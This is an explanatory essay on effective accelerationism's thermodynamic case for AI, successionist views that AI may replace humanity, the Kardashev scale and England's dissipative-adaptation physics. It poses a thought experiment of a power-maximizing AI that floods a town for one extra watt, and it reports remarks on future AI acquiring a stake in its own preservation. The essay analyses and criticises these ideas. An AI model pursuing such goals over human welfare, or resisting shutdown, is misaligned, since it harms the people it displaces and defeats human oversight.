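# Thermodynamic and complexity-maximizing goals for AI in effective accelerationism, and what pursuing them would do to people and the biosphere

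## What would it mean for AI to serve cosmic growth and not human welfare?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022. Its members want people to develop artificial intelligence and other technology as fast as possible, with free markets and little regulation. Its founders base this view on thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and energy. They argue that life and intelligence are ways in which matter captures and spends usable energy, and that a civilization does well when it captures more. Some accelerationists go further and hold that advanced AI should serve this growth wherever it leads, and that human welfare is not the measure of success.

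It is hard to tell how many adherents would put cosmic growth ahead of human welfare. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), a US think tank essay by a writer with some sympathy for e/acc, suggests that most are simply techno-optimists who expect AI to be a tool for humanity. That is one observer's impression, not a survey result. However, the movement's founding document, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gives some support to the stricter reading. In it, the pseudonymous founders Beff Jezos and Bayeslord declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that a mind running on chips would carry the project forward as well as one running on neurons.

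Successionism is the view that AI may or should take humanity's place, even if humans die out. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel described successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir". Samuel reports their argument that AIs could become better than we are, so it would be morally wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, uses the word more broadly, for any ideology that presents the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable.

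Accelerationism and successionism overlap, but many people hold one view without the other. An accelerationist may want AI to cure cancer and make everyone rich without wanting it to replace humanity. A successionist need not care about entropy or free markets, and could want the handover to go slowly. In a talk on succession cited in the Foundation for American Innovation essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that intelligent machines could displace us from existence, and that he was less alarmed than many because he considered them our progeny. That reasoning doesn't depend on thermodynamics. But someone who thinks the growth of energy use or intelligence is what ultimately matters may come to hold both views, because they have no obvious reason to insist that humans be the ones to carry it on.

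In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but still want "posthumans" to replace our biological species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of ourselves, such as minds that have merged with machines or moved onto computers. This is a fair objection to the label, because someone can oppose handing the world to AI without defending the continued existence of ordinary human beings.

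### Energy, entropy and free energy

A kitchen freezer illustrates the physics. To freeze a kilogram of water that is already at 0 °C, a freezer in a 20 °C kitchen must remove 334 kilojoules of heat from it. If this takes 100 kilojoules of electricity, the freezer releases 434 kilojoules of heat into the room, because energy can move and change form but never appears or vanishes. All the energy is still there, but it has lost most of its usefulness, so nobody could run the freezer again on the slightly warmer air.

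Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what an observer can see of it. In Ludwig Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, S is the entropy, W is the number of arrangements, and k is a very small constant. The molecules in a glass of water can be arranged in an immense number of ways that all look the same to us. Freezing holds them in a lattice, which makes W far smaller and so lowers the water's entropy.

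Heat that leaves a body carries away entropy equal to the heat divided by the body's absolute temperature, measured in kelvins above absolute zero. For the water, that is 334,000 joules divided by 273 kelvins, or about 1,220 joules per kelvin.

The second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls, apart from tiny, brief fluctuations. The water is not isolated, so it can lose entropy and freeze as long as the rest of the kitchen gains at least as much entropy as the water loses. The kitchen gains 434,000 joules divided by 293 kelvins, or about 1,480 joules per kelvin, so total entropy rises by about 260 joules per kelvin. Order can therefore grow in one place while total entropy rises, because the ordered thing releases entropy to its surroundings along with its heat.

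That surplus of 260 joules per kelvin is entropy production, the new entropy that a process makes. It can be expressed as a rate per second or as a total over some period. A perfect freezer would have needed only about 24 kilojoules of electricity to make the same ice and would have produced no new entropy. A bad one, with a worn seal, would have produced a great deal, so high entropy production in a freezer is a sign that it works poorly.

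The freezer example applies to anything that puts matter in order. Volkan Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, gives the same account of logic gates, protein-building cells and machines that place single atoms. Each operation lowers the entropy of the matter it acts on, and in steady operation that entropy leaves as heat. Growing trees, growing data centers and landfills all obey the second law.

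Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. It is given by F = U − TS, where U is the energy the system contains, S is its entropy and T is the absolute temperature, here that of the surroundings. Freezing the water reduced U by 334 kilojoules and TS by about 358 kilojoules (293 kelvins times 1,220 joules per kelvin), so F rose by about 24 kilojoules. The ice therefore has more free energy than the water did, even though it contains less energy. An ideal engine running between the warm kitchen and the cold ice could recover those 24 kilojoules as work. The other 76 kilojoules of electricity can never be recovered as work. Within rounding, this loss equals the room's temperature times the entropy produced, because producing entropy and using up free energy are the same process.

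Physics determines how much work is available, but not what the work is for. The Foundation for American Innovation essay describes free energy as a gradient for doing useful work and adds that what counts as "useful" depends on the observer. Its example is an AI that reassembles every atom of the solar system into one intricate crystal. The crystal would be an extremely improbable, low-entropy object, but the essay's question is why anyone would want it.

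### The Kardashev scale

Accelerationists often express their hopes in terms of a scale from astronomy. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev wanted to know how powerful a radio signal an alien civilization could send, and sorted civilizations into three types by the power they use. His Type I was close to the Earth of his own day, Type II had the output of a star and Type III the output of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later filled in the steps between. With P for power in watts, the formula in use today is

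K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10.

Type I then stands at 10¹⁶ watts, Type II at 10²⁶ and Type III at 10³⁶.

Gurses calculates humanity's current K from a world energy supply of 600.3 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). Dividing that by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives an average power of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, which has a base-10 logarithm of 13.3. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of about 0.73.

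The scale is logarithmic, and each tenth of a point means ten times the power, so a value of 0.73 does not mean humanity is nearly three quarters of the way to Type I. Reaching K = 1 would take more than 500 times as much power as people use today. Sagan put the civilization of the early 1970s at around 0.7, and half a century of industrial growth has raised that value only slightly.

The second decimal deserves little weight. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, sets Type II at the Sun's actual output and gets 0.67 for humanity in 2021. It reports values from 0.55 to 0.76 under other versions of the definition.

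K doesn't measure what a civilization uses its power for, because P includes every watt. A power station that supplies a children's ward adds as much to P as one with the same output that supplies an electric heater in an empty field.

### Wanting power for something, and wanting power

An instrumental goal is something a person wants because it helps her get something else, while a final goal is something she wants for itself. A hospital director wants electricity to run ventilators and operating lights, so electricity is an instrumental goal for her, and her patients' health is the final goal, or closer to it. If an engineer shows her how to run the same wards on half the power, she will be glad. Someone whose final goal was using electricity would see the same change as a loss, unless the saved power was used elsewhere.

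In ordinary life the difference is easy to miss, because energy use and human welfare have risen together for so long. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), global energy demand has grown six-fold over the past 75 years, while average life expectancy has risen from 47 years to 74. These figures do not prove that energy caused the longer lives. Vaccines and clean water surely contributed much, but making vaccines and pumping water take energy too. Anyone who cares about people has good reason to want much more energy, especially where people have little of it, and a lot of e/acc's appeal rests on this sound point.

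The same report shows that energy use and human welfare do not track each other exactly. The world economy grew 14-fold on six times the energy, so each joule now supports more than twice as much economic output as it did. According to the think tank Ember, a partner in the Energy Institute report, two-thirds of the world's energy supply is still wasted as heat, and an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of its gasoline equivalent. If engineers eliminated half of that waste and people kept every journey and every warm room they have now, energy supply would fall from about 600 exajoules to 400, and K from 0.73 to 0.71. That would count as a decline on the Kardashev scale, even though people would be no worse off and the air would be much cleaner.

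Energy use can also grow while human welfare collapses. Suppose one world has today's 2 × 10¹³ watts and eight billion people in good health, while another has a thousand times the power, all of it running machines, and nobody alive. The first rates 0.73 on the Kardashev scale and the second 1.03. Someone who values energy as a means would consider the second world a catastrophe, because everything the energy was for is gone. Someone whose only final goal is energy capture would have to call it an improvement, and so would an AI that served cosmic growth in this sense and not human welfare. Maximizing entropy production, complexity or intelligence instead would lead to a different world in each case, and people would fare differently in each.

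### The maximizer

Philosophers and AI researchers work out such consequences by imagining a maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to maximize one stated quantity, Q. It estimates how much Q each available action would produce and always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to maximize electrical power, and it can build one of two dams. One produces 1,000 megawatts and leaves the valley's town standing. The other produces 1,001 megawatts and floods the town. The AI builds the second, and would do so even if the difference were one watt, because the town affects its choice only through power output. If the dam would produce less power without the townspeople to run it, the AI would spare the town, but only for as long as that remained true.

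This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. Today's AI systems do not work by adding up a single physical quantity, and laws, owners, rivals and the limits of its own knowledge would also constrain a real machine. The thought experiment leaves out these constraints, much as a physics teacher leaves out friction, to show what a goal implies when nothing else limits its pursuit.

The dam example works best as a test of what somebody values. A person who holds that energy capture is the final measure of success may still say that the machine should spare the town. In that case she also values the town, and energy capture was never her only final goal. That is a respectable position, but she now has to explain how she would weigh the town against megawatts of power. If she instead accepts that the town will be drowned, her answer is consistent with energy capture being her final measure of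 success.

Accelerationists' third answer is that they never asked for a maximizer. They want many AIs competing with one another, with no single machine in charge of the dams. This is relevant to what is likely to happen to the town, but not to whether its loss would matter.

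## What do effective accelerationists say AI should serve?

Guillaume Verdon, e/acc's most prominent founder, is the best guide to what the movement wants. He is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs energy-efficient chips for AI. Under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, he set out the movement's principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he wrote with Bayeslord in 2022. He restated them in 2026, when the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him for more than an hour and a half in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an episode of the podcast Manifold.

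Verdon built the Jezos persona to provoke. He recalls in the interview that nearly everyone around him in the Bay Area feared AI, so he took the opposite position and used Jezos as an "instrumental character" to express it. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) opens with a slogan in which Jezos tells AI developers that they are building a god in the human image while e/acc builds "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Such slogans are weaker evidence of what Verdon believes than the *Notes* and the interview, where he gives reasons.

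### From molecules to markets

Jezos and Bayeslord start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that, under conditions he states, matter driven by an outside source of energy tends towards arrangements with a history of absorbing and dissipating work. They drop those conditions and conclude, much more broadly, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

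They treat evolution as a special case of this rule. When a bacterium divides, two cells consume sugar where one did before, so free energy turns into entropy faster. They say this is why living things replicate. In their view, intelligence does what evolution does, but on a shorter timescale. Natural selection may need thousands of generations to fit a species to its food supply, while an animal that notices where berries grow can adjust in an afternoon. They also expect consciousness to appear once intelligence reaches a certain scale, but offer no evidence for this.

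Jezos and Bayeslord then move from single minds to groups. They call a company or a state a "meta-organism", many agents acting as one larger whole. Meta-organisms compete for resources, and in a capitalist economy the resources tend to go to those that are useful to civilization. For example, a shipping firm that finds a shorter route earns more and can buy more ships, so the economy has in effect learned the route. Jezos and Bayeslord conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, which finds energy and uses it to maintain and grow civilization.

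So far they have only described the world. They turn to recommendation when they write that one goal of e/acc is to acknowledge this principle and to "help its acceleration". Later they say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilizations. The quotation marks around that phrase are theirs, and they presumably don't think that the universe wants anything. But they give no separate reason why people should help a process along just because physics favors it.

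The argument also switches from *entropy* to *utility*. In the early steps, matter captures free energy and converts it to entropy. By the time the "will of the universe" appears, civilizations convert free energy to utility. Entropy is a physical quantity with a formula, but Jezos and Bayeslord never define utility, and mostly use the word for whatever helps something acquire resources and grow. Ordinary readers are likely to take it to mean "benefit to somebody", which makes the goal sound much kinder.

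These effective accelerationists conclude from this chain of reasoning that they have no allegiance to the biological substrate, and they support that position with several arguments. They argue that most free energy lies outside the solar system, so minds that want to reach it will need bodies hardier than biological ones. They also argue that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe has no reason to stop at the human form. They add that human beings would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared the species that branched off from it, and they compare the human-centered view of intelligence to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

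They do care whether the machines are conscious. They write of carrying "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, and they dismiss the worry that AI might be clever and feel nothing, because they expect such "zombie" minds to lose out to conscious ones. If unconscious machines outcompeted conscious ones instead, preserving consciousness would conflict with pursuing whatever thermodynamics favors, and nothing in the *Notes* shows which would take priority.

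### Energy capture in place of pleasure

In the interview with Hsu, Verdon presents e/acc as a moral theory that describes "what is good, what is moral from first principles", and he says those principles come from physics. He argues against hedonic utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. He associates this view with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as it can. Many effective altruists fear advanced AI, and the name "effective accelerationism" is a response to the name of their movement.

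When critics ask Verdon why he wants to maximize suffering, he asks what suffering is and says that, from the standpoint of physics, "it's not even an objective thing". He regards pleasure and pain as noisy signals of how likely a creature is to survive. He calls free energy capture "just a much better metric for the progress of civilization" because he believes he can derive it from the equations of physics.

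For Verdon, the metric tracks persistence. A living thing has to keep taking in free energy to survive, and it does this better if it can predict its surroundings. He concludes that every system that tries to last is under pressure to become smarter and capture more energy. He appeals to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, although Friston's "free energy" is a statistical measure related to surprise, not a store of usable energy. Verdon says he is working with people from Friston's circle on papers that will set out the theory more carefully.

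Verdon wants to maximize the "coherence time of civilization", borrowing the physicist's term for how long a quantum system keeps its state. He doesn't settle what has to persist, so it is hard to say what this would mean for people. He describes a trade-off: a lineage that stays the same becomes unfit and dies out, while one that changes quickly may survive but have less and less in common with its origins. If machines built by humans carried on trading and exploring long after the last human had died, Verdon would probably say that civilization had persisted, because he says he wants to be impartial about what carries it on. Many people would say that their civilization had ended and something else had replaced it.

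At the end of the main interview, Hsu asks what Verdon would tell a talented young man badly frightened by talk of AI catastrophe. Verdon advises following the "Kardashev gradient". In mathematics, a gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, so he means that the young man should find what he can do that most helps civilization move up the Kardashev scale. Verdon says he followed this rule when he gave up a secure career in quantum computing to design chips.

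Those chips, however, show a problem with the rule. Verdon hopes to get 10,000 times more intelligence from each watt, so a data center that draws a gigawatt today could do the same work on 100 kilowatts. Measured by energy capture, civilization would lose nearly a gigawatt of progress, even though it would lose no intelligence. Near the end of the recording, Verdon multiplies the power that civilization uses by the intelligence it gets per watt, and calls the product, the total intelligence of civilization, "the ultimate good". The Kardashev scale measures only the first factor. Free energy capture, which he offered as the measure of progress, is therefore one part of something he values more.

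### What Verdon wants for people

Much of the interview is about human welfare. Verdon wants AI to improve medicine and lengthen healthy life. He hopes it will help people change their own genes and gain higher intelligence, longer lifespans and a better quality of life, and says "you can't even put a price on that". He asks listeners to imagine two versions of Earth, one that accelerates and one that a fearful world government holds back. On the accelerating Earth, people live very long and very well, and much of the computing has moved to satellites around the Sun, which takes pressure off the Earth's resources. Humanity there can also deflect an asteroid that hits the other Earth.

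He hopes to "engineer a symbiotic outcome" in which people and machines don't live as parasites on each other. He wants both sides to adjust, so besides the problem of aligning machines with human will, he asks how people might align their culture with the persistence of machines. He says current systems have little or no interest in preserving themselves. But if later systems acquire that interest, a human faction that fears a war with them and wants to unplug them and bomb the data centers could start one.

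Verdon thinks biological intelligence is "totally underexplored" because it uses so little energy, and he doesn't expect machines simply to replace it. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while he guesses that a leading AI model may need something like a megawatt, though he is unsure of the figure. This is a reason to value brains, but it depends on the current state of engineering, and he expects the efficiency gap to close, or nearly close, within about a decade.

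He most firmly opposes a singleton, a single AI so far ahead of the rest that whoever controls it can control everyone. "The greatest danger is actually a huge gap in capabilities", he says, whether between companies or countries. He imagines a world government that combines the top laboratories, persuades the public that it can't be trusted with AI, and then uses its own AI to manufacture consent. He says, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen." To prevent it, he proposes open-source models and a "Second Amendment" for AI computing power, by analogy with the right to bear arms in the US Constitution. He wants even Elon Musk, whom he admires, to have competitors. He has softened slightly on regulation. He used to favor pure decentralization and now thinks some balance is right, but he still wants no AI regulation for the time being.

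In the future Verdon describes, everyone owns a personal AI that learns from them and is "an extension of themselves". Such a machine would serve its owner. He does not propose in the interview that an AI be given the goal of capturing free energy. He holds that goal for civilization, and expects markets to move civilization towards it while individual people and machines pursue their own ends. Critics who see e/acc as a plan to build one machine with a thermodynamic goal are wrong about the design, though they may still be right about the values, because Verdon also accepts that some machines will have no owner.

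### Prediction, means, yardstick or final goal

"AI should serve the growth of intelligence and energy use" can mean at least four things. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what each implies about a world that uses a thousand times as much power as ours and has no living people.

| Reading | What the speaker believes | Verdict on the world without people |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Intelligence and energy use will keep growing | It may come; whether it is good is a separate matter |
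| Means to human welfare | Growth is good because it makes human lives longer and better | A catastrophe |
| Yardstick of progress | Energy capture shows how far a civilization has come | Progress on the gauge, unless the gauge has stopped tracking what matters |
| Final goal | Growth is good in itself, whoever or whatever carries it on | A success |

Verdon's statements support all four readings. He is predicting when he says that climbing the Kardashev scale is "our destiny" and that the various post-human paths are "where things are gonna go no matter what". He treats growth as a means when he talks about medicine and the asteroid. His word "metric" implies a measure, and his phrase "the ultimate good" plainly describes a final goal.

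A person can consistently hold several of these views at once, just as a doctor can predict that a patient will recover, use his temperature to follow the recovery, and want him well for his own sake. But it is a mistake to support one view with evidence for another. Someone can accept that energy capture is inevitable and that it has made people richer, and still doubt that it is good in itself.

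Verdon's phrase "accelerate or die", which recurs through the interview, is both a prediction and advice. As a prediction, it means that groups that adopt technology will outcompete groups that refuse it. As advice, it means that people who want their families or ideas to last should join the faster group. This advice appeals to what people already care about, so it gives them a reason to accelerate only while acceleration protects those things, and no reason to welcome a future without them.

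Verdon's talk of destiny also seems to conflict with his urgency. He says that nobody has the power to stop progress, but also that a world government could stifle it and that he would rather die than see this happen. He may mean that growth will continue somewhere in the universe in the long run, even though any particular civilization can fail. But then the outcome on Earth depends partly on what people choose, and they need a reason to choose one outcome over another.

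He is less consistent about suffering. He rejects it as a measure of progress because it isn't a concept in physics. Yet he says people shouldn't "cause unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future, and he objects to his opponents partly because the regime they want would cause "a lot of suffering". He calls decentralized AI the most moral option because it would prevent wars and save lives. These are ordinary humane reasons, and good ones. He could try to derive them from persistence by arguing that wars and tyrannies make civilizations fragile, but that argument wouldn't rule out a war that killed a minority of a civilization's people and left it stronger.

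Most of his examples are consistent with both readings. In his two versions of Earth, the accelerating one gets the energy, the intelligence and the long, happy lives, so someone who cares only about human welfare would pick the same planet as someone who cares only about energy. A useful test needs a case where those two people would choose differently, and Hsu puts two such cases to him.

In one, Hsu voices the objection of a person who doesn't care how much better the successors are, because "if humans go away, nothing can compensate me for that". Verdon says he understands, and explains the feeling as a product of natural selection, since ancestors who didn't want their genes to continue would have left no descendants. He then asks the objector to look at the whole game from outside, where every tribe and every idea is competing to persist. He never says that human extinction would be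 good or that it would be a loss to be prevented, but he seems to offer the outside view to make the objection look parochial.

In the other, Hsu imagines aliens who visit the solar system and are impressed that its inhabitants capture half the Sun's energy. He says this is "quite a different goal" from human happiness and may call for minds very unlike ours. He asks whether it is what accelerationists want. "Yeah, totally", Verdon replies, adding that it "doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind". He endorses the final goal and predicts that humans needn't lose out from its pursuit.

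Verdon expects some people to redesign their genes and others to merge with machines. He also expects "pure synthetics", machines with no remaining tie to human beings. He says he is "at peace with all these paths happening", which falls short of wanting the synthetics to replace everyone else. Overall, he seems to treat the growth of intelligence as the final measure of success, to expect humans to benefit from it, and to have strong commitments to human life and liberty that he hasn't derived from his theory. If humans didn't benefit, the theory alone would give him no reason to object.

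### Who shares the view

The idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence is older than e/acc. The *Notes* credit it in a footnote to the British philosopher Nick Land, and call his writing the founding text of accelerationism. Verdon told his interviewers that he is "Landian" in the specific sense that he believes capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. A person can accept that markets process information and still think they should do so for people's benefit.

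According to Vox, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". But in a passage of his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which *The Memetics of AI Successionism* reproduces, he wrote that people "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". That fits a view of technology as a means far better than it fits a final goal that machines could pursue without us. Vox also reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. He could have invested in its efficient chips without holding any view about the cosmos.

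People who would openly accept AI replacing humanity often do so for other reasons. In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI good enough that people would want it to take over from humanity. Vox's Sigal Samuel attended and met staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. One researcher from a major AI company told her that it was fine if no humans survived, because the AIs had learned from human text and something of the human spirit would live on.

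Faggella's argument is about consciousness and moral value. He compares humanity to a torch that carries a flame, and asks whether something else might carry it further. By his standard, a galaxy full of energy-hungry machines that felt nothing would be a failure, even if it ranked high on the Kardashev scale. Richard Sutton argues differently, sharing Moravec's view of machines as our progeny and asking whether any parent would want a button that turns a misbehaving child off. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a passage in which an interviewer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, and he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

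Elon Musk's position seems to have moved. In 2014, Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts, he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for something else. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands over control. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* relays the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection of Musk's 2015 birthday party, where Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing.

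In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this as a call to replace humanity, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who found it terrifying. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) adds that Musk still has concerns about AI safety. The metaphor suggests that humanity's job ends when the machines start up, but Musk didn't say in that sentence what should happen to people afterwards, and one short post is weak evidence of his final goals.

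None of this shows how many people hold the view. Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view", and where Faggella's guests work lends her claim some support. But Faggella told a dissenting speaker that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Attendance at an invitation-only event on replacing humanity can show that some insiders hold such views, but not what share of insiders do.

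Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites a larger number, the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a "handover" of control to AI. These are largely the people accelerationists regard as opponents, and they usually hope a benevolent AI would look after humanity, so it would be a mistake to add them to a count of people with thermodynamic goals. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an engineer at a large laboratory who calls rule by AI "not my preferred outcome" and merely better than everyone dying. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote this, so her percentage is best taken as an impression.

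Jan Kulveit, who wrote *The Memetics of AI Successionism* in 2025, thinks such ideas could spread whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. A philosophy that treats replacing humanity as noble or inevitable relieves that tension. Kulveit cites the opening of the e/acc *Notes* as an example of how the difficulty of moral philosophy leaves room for impressive-sounding arguments. In the comments, Richard Ngo objected that one could write much the same essay about people who fear AI, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyze opponents before answering them. Ngo has a point, and Verdon also psychoanalyzes his opponents when he jokes that people who worry about AI have an anxiety disorder. Kulveit does think successionist ideologies are false as well as dangerous, and gives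 some reasons in an appendix. One reason, which applies directly to Verdon's talk of destiny, is that people should distrust anyone who claims to understand "the arc of history", because every genocidal ideology has made the same claim.

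## Does physics favor intelligent, energy-hungry systems?

Verdon's talk of destiny rests on the claim that the universe "exponentially favors" energy-hungry matter, which *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* draws from Jeremy England's work. England, a biophysicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know how matter could come to look fitted to its surroundings without a designer, and perhaps without genes. He and his colleagues used an exponential law to derive a formula that compares the chances of two outcomes. But the formula covers only one kind of system, and dissipation only partly determines which outcome is more likely.

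### Why a game of billiards never runs backwards

Billiard balls roll to a stop because friction turns their motion into heat in the cloth. A film of the game run backwards would show the cloth's molecules giving that heat back as a coordinated push. Newton's laws allow this, but nobody has ever seen it. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published an exact rule for how improbable such a reversal is:

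P(reverse) / P(forward) = exp(−Q / kT)

P(forward) is the probability that a system in contact with surroundings at absolute temperature T takes one exact path, down to the motion of every molecule. P(reverse) is the probability that it retraces the path if someone flips all its velocities and runs any outside force backwards. Q is the heat the system releases along the way, and k is Boltzmann's constant. Q/T is the entropy the surroundings gain, so a path that adds more entropy to them is harder to undo.

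If a molecule changes shape and releases 3kT of heat, the reverse change is about a twentieth as probable. At 10kT, it is 1/22,000 as probable. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong essay that examines e/acc's use of England's work, uses billiards to show how quickly the reverse becomes less likely as more heat is released. A 170-gram ball rolling at two meters per second releases about 0.34 joules as it stops, which is about 8 × 10¹⁹ kT at room temperature. The relative probability of the reverse, written as a decimal, would begin with more than 10¹⁹ zeros.

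The word "exponentially" comes from Crooks's relation, which compares a process with its own reverse. The relation explains why the ashes of a burned library never turn back into books, but not how likely the library was to burn. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, an introduction to England's work, reports much the same objection from an anonymous referee, that although a path that absorbs work is likelier than its own reverse, a completely different path from the same starting point may be likelier still.

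### From molecules to things people can observe

Nobody can follow every molecule in a Petri dish. A biologist sees that the dish holds 1,000 bacteria, which fits an enormous number of molecular arrangements. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, therefore work with a version of Crooks's relation for observable states:

P(II → I) / P(I → II) = ⟨exp(−ΔS)⟩

I and II are two observable states, such as 1,000 bacteria and 2,000 bacteria. ΔS is the total entropy produced along a path from I to II, in units of k. It includes both the change in the system's entropy and the entropy its surroundings gain. The angle brackets mean an average over all paths from I to II.

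The mean entropy production can overstate how hard a change is to reverse. Suppose a system can get from I to II by two equally common paths, one of which produces 1 unit of entropy and the other 9. The mean is 5 units, and exp(−5) is 0.007. But the average of exp(−1) and exp(−9) is 0.18, almost all of it from the low-entropy path, so the change is about 27 times easier to reverse than one would estimate from the mean.

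The relation also yields a stronger form of the second law. As Marsh explains, the average entropy produced in going from I to II must be at least the natural logarithm of P(I → II) / P(II → I). A change that is a million times likelier than its reverse must therefore produce at least 13.8 units of entropy. This applies to living things, because bacteria divide and practically never merge back into one. However, the relation only sets a minimum, which is a poor guide to what a system aims at or tends towards. A bakery needs a minimum amount of energy to bake a loaf, but it doesn't follow that bakeries tend to use as much energy as possible.

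### Comparing two possible futures

England's argument needs one more step. Suppose a system starts in state I and could end up in either II or III. Perunov and colleagues divide the relation for one outcome by the relation for the other and take logarithms. After some simplifying assumptions, among them that the driving lasts a long time, they get

ln [P(I → II) / P(I → III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

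Each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III. If the right-hand side comes out positive, II is the likelier outcome.

Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit an outcome, the same quantity as Boltzmann's W. A disordered outcome has more arrangements than an ordered one and is therefore more likely, which is why systems ordinarily tend towards disorder.

R is the chance that the system would return to its starting state if the process ran in reverse. A higher R makes an outcome more likely because R mostly reflects the barriers between the start and the outcome, and a lower barrier, like a low mountain pass, makes travel easier in both directions. Driven matter is therefore more likely to end up in a state it can reach by a few easy steps.

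Ψ is the average heat released on the way to an outcome, in units of kT. This is the term accelerationists have in mind. Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from one path to another, and it makes an outcome less likely. If the heat follows a bell curve, Φ is half the variance. Suppose one outcome releases 12 units on average with a variance of 20, and another releases 5 with a variance of 2. Subtracting Φ from Ψ gives 12 − 10 = 2 for the first and 5 − 1 = 4 for the second. With Ω and R equal, the second is about seven times as likely, though it releases less than half as much heat on average.

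Perunov and colleagues predict that, among outcomes that are equally disordered and equally accessible, the likely ones will be those that the system reached by dissipating heat heavily and reliably. They say explicitly that their formula does not predict that matter will maximize Ψ. Disorder and accessibility also affect likelihood, so an outcome that scores 50 units higher on dissipation is still less likely if it scores 80 lower on the other two terms. The journal version (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2016) arranges the terms somewhat differently. The LessWrong essay explains that the first term in that version measures how far each outcome lies from thermal equilibrium and favors the nearer one.

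Their simplest example is a particle in the middle of three hollows in a row, separated by barriers of equal height. Heat occasionally jolts the particle over a barrier, and at first it is as likely to go left as right. Then an outside force makes the left hollow and the left barrier rise and fall together. Jumping left becomes much easier when the barrier is low, but jumping back never gets easier because the barrier's height above the left hollow stays the same. If the barriers are normally 10kT high and the left one rises and falls by 5kT, the particle is about 150 times as likely to jump left as right at the best moment, and about 27 times as likely over a whole cycle. A jump left at the best moment releases 5kT of heat.

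The heat comes from the jump. While the particle sits in the left hollow, it moves up and down, and whatever work the force does on it during the rise comes back during the fall. So the particle dissipated energy to reach its final position, but it need not keep dissipating energy there. A system can also produce a lot of heat by cycling through the same states, but Perunov and colleagues show that such loops raise Ψ and Φ equally, so they don't make an outcome more likely.

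All this holds for matter that is in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature stays constant, and that something outside drives by doing work on it. Lightning can drive a puddle of chemicals, and sunlight drives the Earth. Without a drive, matter can give off heat on average only by losing internal energy, as cooling coffee does.

### Chemicals that find the fuel

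England's group published two simulations in July 2017 that still provide some of the best evidence for dissipative adaptation. In *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*, Horowitz and England (2017) simulated a chemical soup with a random network of reactions. Outside energy sources could boost some of the reactions, but only weakly except at rare combinations of concentrations. The soup would have to reach one of these combinations by chance and then stay there.

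Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) reports that the researchers ran the soup of 25 chemicals from many random starting points until it settled. Often it settled into an equilibrium in which every reaction ran as fast forwards as backwards. But it reached states of extreme boosting, in the 99th percentile of what was possible, four times as often as expected.

In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England (2017) simulated particles that could bond with one another while a rhythmic force acted on them. The particles formed and broke bonds until their structures resonated with the force, as a swing goes higher when the pushes match its rhythm. These structures absorbed more work, which helped stabilize them.

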